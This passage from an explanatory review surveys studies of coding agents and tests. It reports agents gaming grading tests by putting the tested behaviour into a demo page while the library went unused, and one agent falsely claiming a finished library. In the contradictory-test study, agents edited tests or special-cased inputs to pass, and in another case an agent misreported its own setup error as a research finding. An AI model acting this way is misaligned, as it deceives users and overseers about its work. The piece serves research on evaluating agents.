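The effect on success is much less certain. None of the four differences is statistically significant, but the data would also fit a real loss for the models that stopped writing tests. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6.4 points worse to 1.2 points better for Kimi, and from 5.8 points worse to 2.2 points better for DeepSeek. On the issues where those two models stopped writing test files, they lost 91 earlier successes and gained 59 new ones. That suggests some harm, but this comparison is less fair than the one across all 500 issues because each model's behaviour determined which issues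 were included.

GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 issues that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. The new tests may have helped with some issues and misled the model on others, or the changes may be due to chance. Chen, Peng and colleagues ran each prompt only once per issue, so they can't separate these explanations.

The experiment is still better evidence than the correlations, because the researchers set the instruction and the issues stayed the same, but it wasn't perfectly controlled. The earlier runs came from a public leaderboard, and for some models they used a different version of mini-SWE-agent or a different service for running the model. The instruction not to write tests also replaced the standard advice about edge cases, so it may have discouraged other kinds of checking. The agents could still run the project's existing tests, so the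 results are about the value of adding test files to a repository that already has some, and don't show that an agent could do without tests altogether.

### A perfect score from an unused library

All these success rates depend on the benchmark's tests. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) examined what happens to the parts of a request that the tests don't cover when an agent can run the tests that will grade its work. The task was to recreate a data table written for React, a framework for building web pages, as a library for Angular, a different framework, so that other developers could use it in their own programs. The request explicitly asked for reusable building blocks, not one large demo.

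The grading suite had 222 tests of how the table behaves, such as what happens when a user sorts a column. The original React table passed all of them, so no test required incorrect behavior. The tests needed a web page, so to run them an agent also had to build a demo page. The agent could see each test's name and whether it had passed, but not its code.

GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, attempted the task three times with each model under each of three conditions. In the first, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run the tests, but the prompt described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, the prompt left out that warning and some other guidance. The researchers then checked whether row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation really worked through the library.

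| Agent and condition | Tests passed in each run, of 222 | Runs with library parts missing or unused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, no tests | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude, tests with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude, tests without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT, no tests | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT, tests with warning | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT, tests without warning | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

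In seven of the twelve runs with access to the tests, the agent put some of the tested behaviour directly into the demo page. The library either lacked that behaviour or had its own version that nothing used. One GPT run scored 221 with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, though the agent said in its closing message that the Angular table was implemented.

The researchers confirmed this by disabling parts of the library. One Claude run and one GPT run had both passed all 29 tests of column resizing. When they disabled the library's resizing code, the Claude version failed 12 tests, but the GPT version still passed all 29 because its demo page never called that code.

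In the GPT run that scored 161, the agent could have run the tests but never did. It built a real but incomplete library, much like those from the runs without access to the tests. This fits the researchers' view that using the tests changed what the agent built, although a single run is weak evidence.

Access to correct tests clearly improved the table's behaviour. Without them, the agents left between 33 and 74 behaviours wrong or missing, and their own tests didn't reveal this. One Claude agent considered testing its library in a real browser but decided its unit tests covered the logic. With the supplied tests, the Claude agents wrote no test files of their own, compared with 10 or 11 per run without them. They also left out the file needed to publish the library for other developers, which they included in every run without the supplied tests.

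The contrast between the conditions may be somewhat exaggerated, because none of the six runs without tests included a demo page where the agents could have duplicated the library's behaviour. The researchers built the pages needed to grade those runs. Eighteen runs on one task also can't show how common the problem is. The task does show that a better test suite isn't always the remedy. Every test was correct, and a user who only wanted a working page would have been satisfied. Catching the failure required checking how the code was organised as well as what it did.

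### Requirements from code review

Maintainers, the people responsible for a software project, often ask for changes to a patch that already works. For example, they may want it to stay compatible with older programs or report errors in a certain way. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned such review comments into tests in *SWE-Gate*. They collected requirements from real reviews, used language models to find places in 75 Python projects where similar requirements would make sense, and inserted a bug at each place. This produced 303 tasks, each with one set of tests for the bug and another for the requirement.

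In one task, a data tool silently accepts a type of number that it can't save, and the repair should make it report an error. The additional requirement is for the error message to name the unsupported type. A patch that reports only "unsupported type" fixes the bug but fails the test for this requirement. Every task came with one reference patch that passed the tests for both the bug and the additional requirement, and another that passed only the tests for the bug. This shows that the requirement was achievable and didn't follow automatically from fixing the bug.

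Four models attempted each task twice, once with the requirement written out and once without it. They couldn't see either set of tests. In the table, a working patch is one that passed the tests for the bug.

| Model | Working patches (%), requirement omitted | Working patches (%), requirement stated | Of these, met the requirement (%), omitted | Of these, met the requirement (%), stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
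| GPT-5.5 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 54.6 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6 | 61.7 | 50.7 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0 | 66.7 | 54.2 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8 | 9.2 | 20.8 | 46.4 |

When the requirement was stated, the models produced 644 working patches, of which 221, or about a third, violated it. A vague request can't explain these failures. When the requirement was omitted, nearly half of GPT-5.5's working patches violated it, but those cases are harder to interpret because audits of SWE-bench criticised tests for unstated requirements as too strict.

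Stating the requirement helped overall. GPT-5.5 fixed the bug and met the requirement on 52.8% of the tasks when it was stated and 41.3% when it wasn't. But all four models produced fewer working patches when the requirement was stated, and GPT-5.4-mini's rate fell by almost ten percentage points. The added requirement may have led the models away from a simpler repair that worked. Each model had only one run per task and condition, so the smaller differences could be chance.

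The models had particular difficulty with requirements that went beyond the reported bug. When a repair also had to cover related cases, 63.0% of GPT-5.5's working patches met the requirement, compared with 81.6% when the repair had to distinguish a missing value from an empty one.

Some of the requirements concern security, including a group on escaping and quoting, which keep a program from treating a user's text as part of a command. Among working patches, 68.3% of GPT-5.5's met the requirements in this group, compared with 55.9% of DeepSeek's and 51.1% of GPT-5.4-mini's. He and colleagues did not test whether attackers could exploit the failures, so these figures don't measure how many patches had security holes. They also graded only the final patch, so their results don't show whether repeated revision makes code more or less secure. The earlier trial in which models received a security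 detector's warnings suggests that revision can help when the feedback covers security. Ordinary functional tests seldom cover it, so a revision could introduce a weakness without changing any test result the agent sees.

*SWE-Gate* also gives only indirect evidence of what maintainers would accept. Its requirements are based on real review comments, but no maintainer judged the patches, and the benchmark excludes requests about naming, formatting and anything else that is hard to test automatically. A patch that passes both sets of tests could still be hard to read or a poor fit for the project.

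### Tests that contradict the request

A faulty test can make an agent choose between following the request and passing the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents chose to pass the test. The researchers altered tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench so that at least one test contradicted the description, or two tests contradicted each other. The instructions gave the description priority over the tests, so the right response was to fail the tests and explain why. An agent could pass only by changing the tests or working around them, for example by treating the tested input as a special case.

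GPT-5 passed 76% of the repository tasks in which one expected output was wrong, and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. On short LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong expected output, it passed only 2.9%. The agents also had more tools in the repositories, so the size of the codebase may not fully explain the difference.

Several conditions changed the rate:

- Wording. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% under a loose prompt and 1% when told to stop and report any faulty test. In repositories, a similar change only lowered its rate from 66% to 54%.
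- Repeated feedback. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. It also raised the pass rate on the contradictory repository tasks from 33% to 38%.
- A way out. When agents could end the run by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate on contradictory repository tasks fell from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.
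- Access to the tests. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero but also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests without changing them avoided that loss. It worked best for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly passed by editing tests, but it didn't stop other workarounds.

The result for repeated feedback is especially relevant to repair loops. More rounds gave the agents more chances to fix their code, but also more chances to abandon the request and just satisfy the test. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini also used language models to look for these workarounds afterwards. The models caught 86–89% of them on the short problems and 42–65% in repositories, where a suspicious change is easier to miss.

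These rates apply only to tasks with a deliberate contradiction, so GPT-5's 76% is not the rate at which it tampers with tests in ordinary work. Many of the overly strict tests in SWE-bench require something the request leaves open, and an agent can pass those without violating the request. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer Claude models in the study had lower rates than Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the figures should not be applied to the agents of late 2026. They do show that the same model can behave very differently depending on its instructions and whether it has an acceptable way to stop.

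### When the specification is wrong or there are no tests

Sometimes the specification given to an agent is faulty. *SLR-Eval* reports that 24 of the 26 software benchmarks used for recent major model releases assume that the specification is correct and complete. *SLR-Eval* instead tests whether agents can find the faults, using 58 design proposals from projects such as Linux, Kubernetes and Python.

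One proposal for Kubernetes, which runs programs across many computers, dealt with jobs that work only if all their parts run at once. It was meant to start those parts together, but it still reserved resources for one part at a time. If two jobs each needed four graphics processors and only four were available, each job could take two and wait for two more. An agent could implement this design perfectly and pass tests based on it without solving the original problem.

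In *SLR-Eval*, agents received the first version of each proposal, along with the code and earlier design documents, and had to identify faults and suggest changes. They were graded on how well their answers matched what the projects' own experts later raised. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the 23 agents, at 0.447 out of 1, and 35.6% of the criteria were not met by any agent. The scale is demanding because it combines the comments of about 15 reviewers per proposal and gives no credit for valid points that none of them made. One expert working alone would probably also score well below 1. Even so, *SLR-Eval* shows a large gap between implementing a specification and noticing what is wrong with it.

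Epoch AI, a research group, has tested how models perform on work that no test suite can confirm is finished. It gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of those standards on average in this first round. They did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement.

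In one failure from that round, GPT-6 Astra was testing other language models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities instead of correcting its setup. The execution feedback was accurate, but GPT-6 Astra misdiagnosed the cause, and no failed test contradicted its diagnosis.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard, not even the two that led Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities.

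Most of Epoch AI's tasks didn't involve programming, and one organisation's standards may not match another's, so the results are only indirect evidence about code. Some tasks no longer need this scrutiny. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try.
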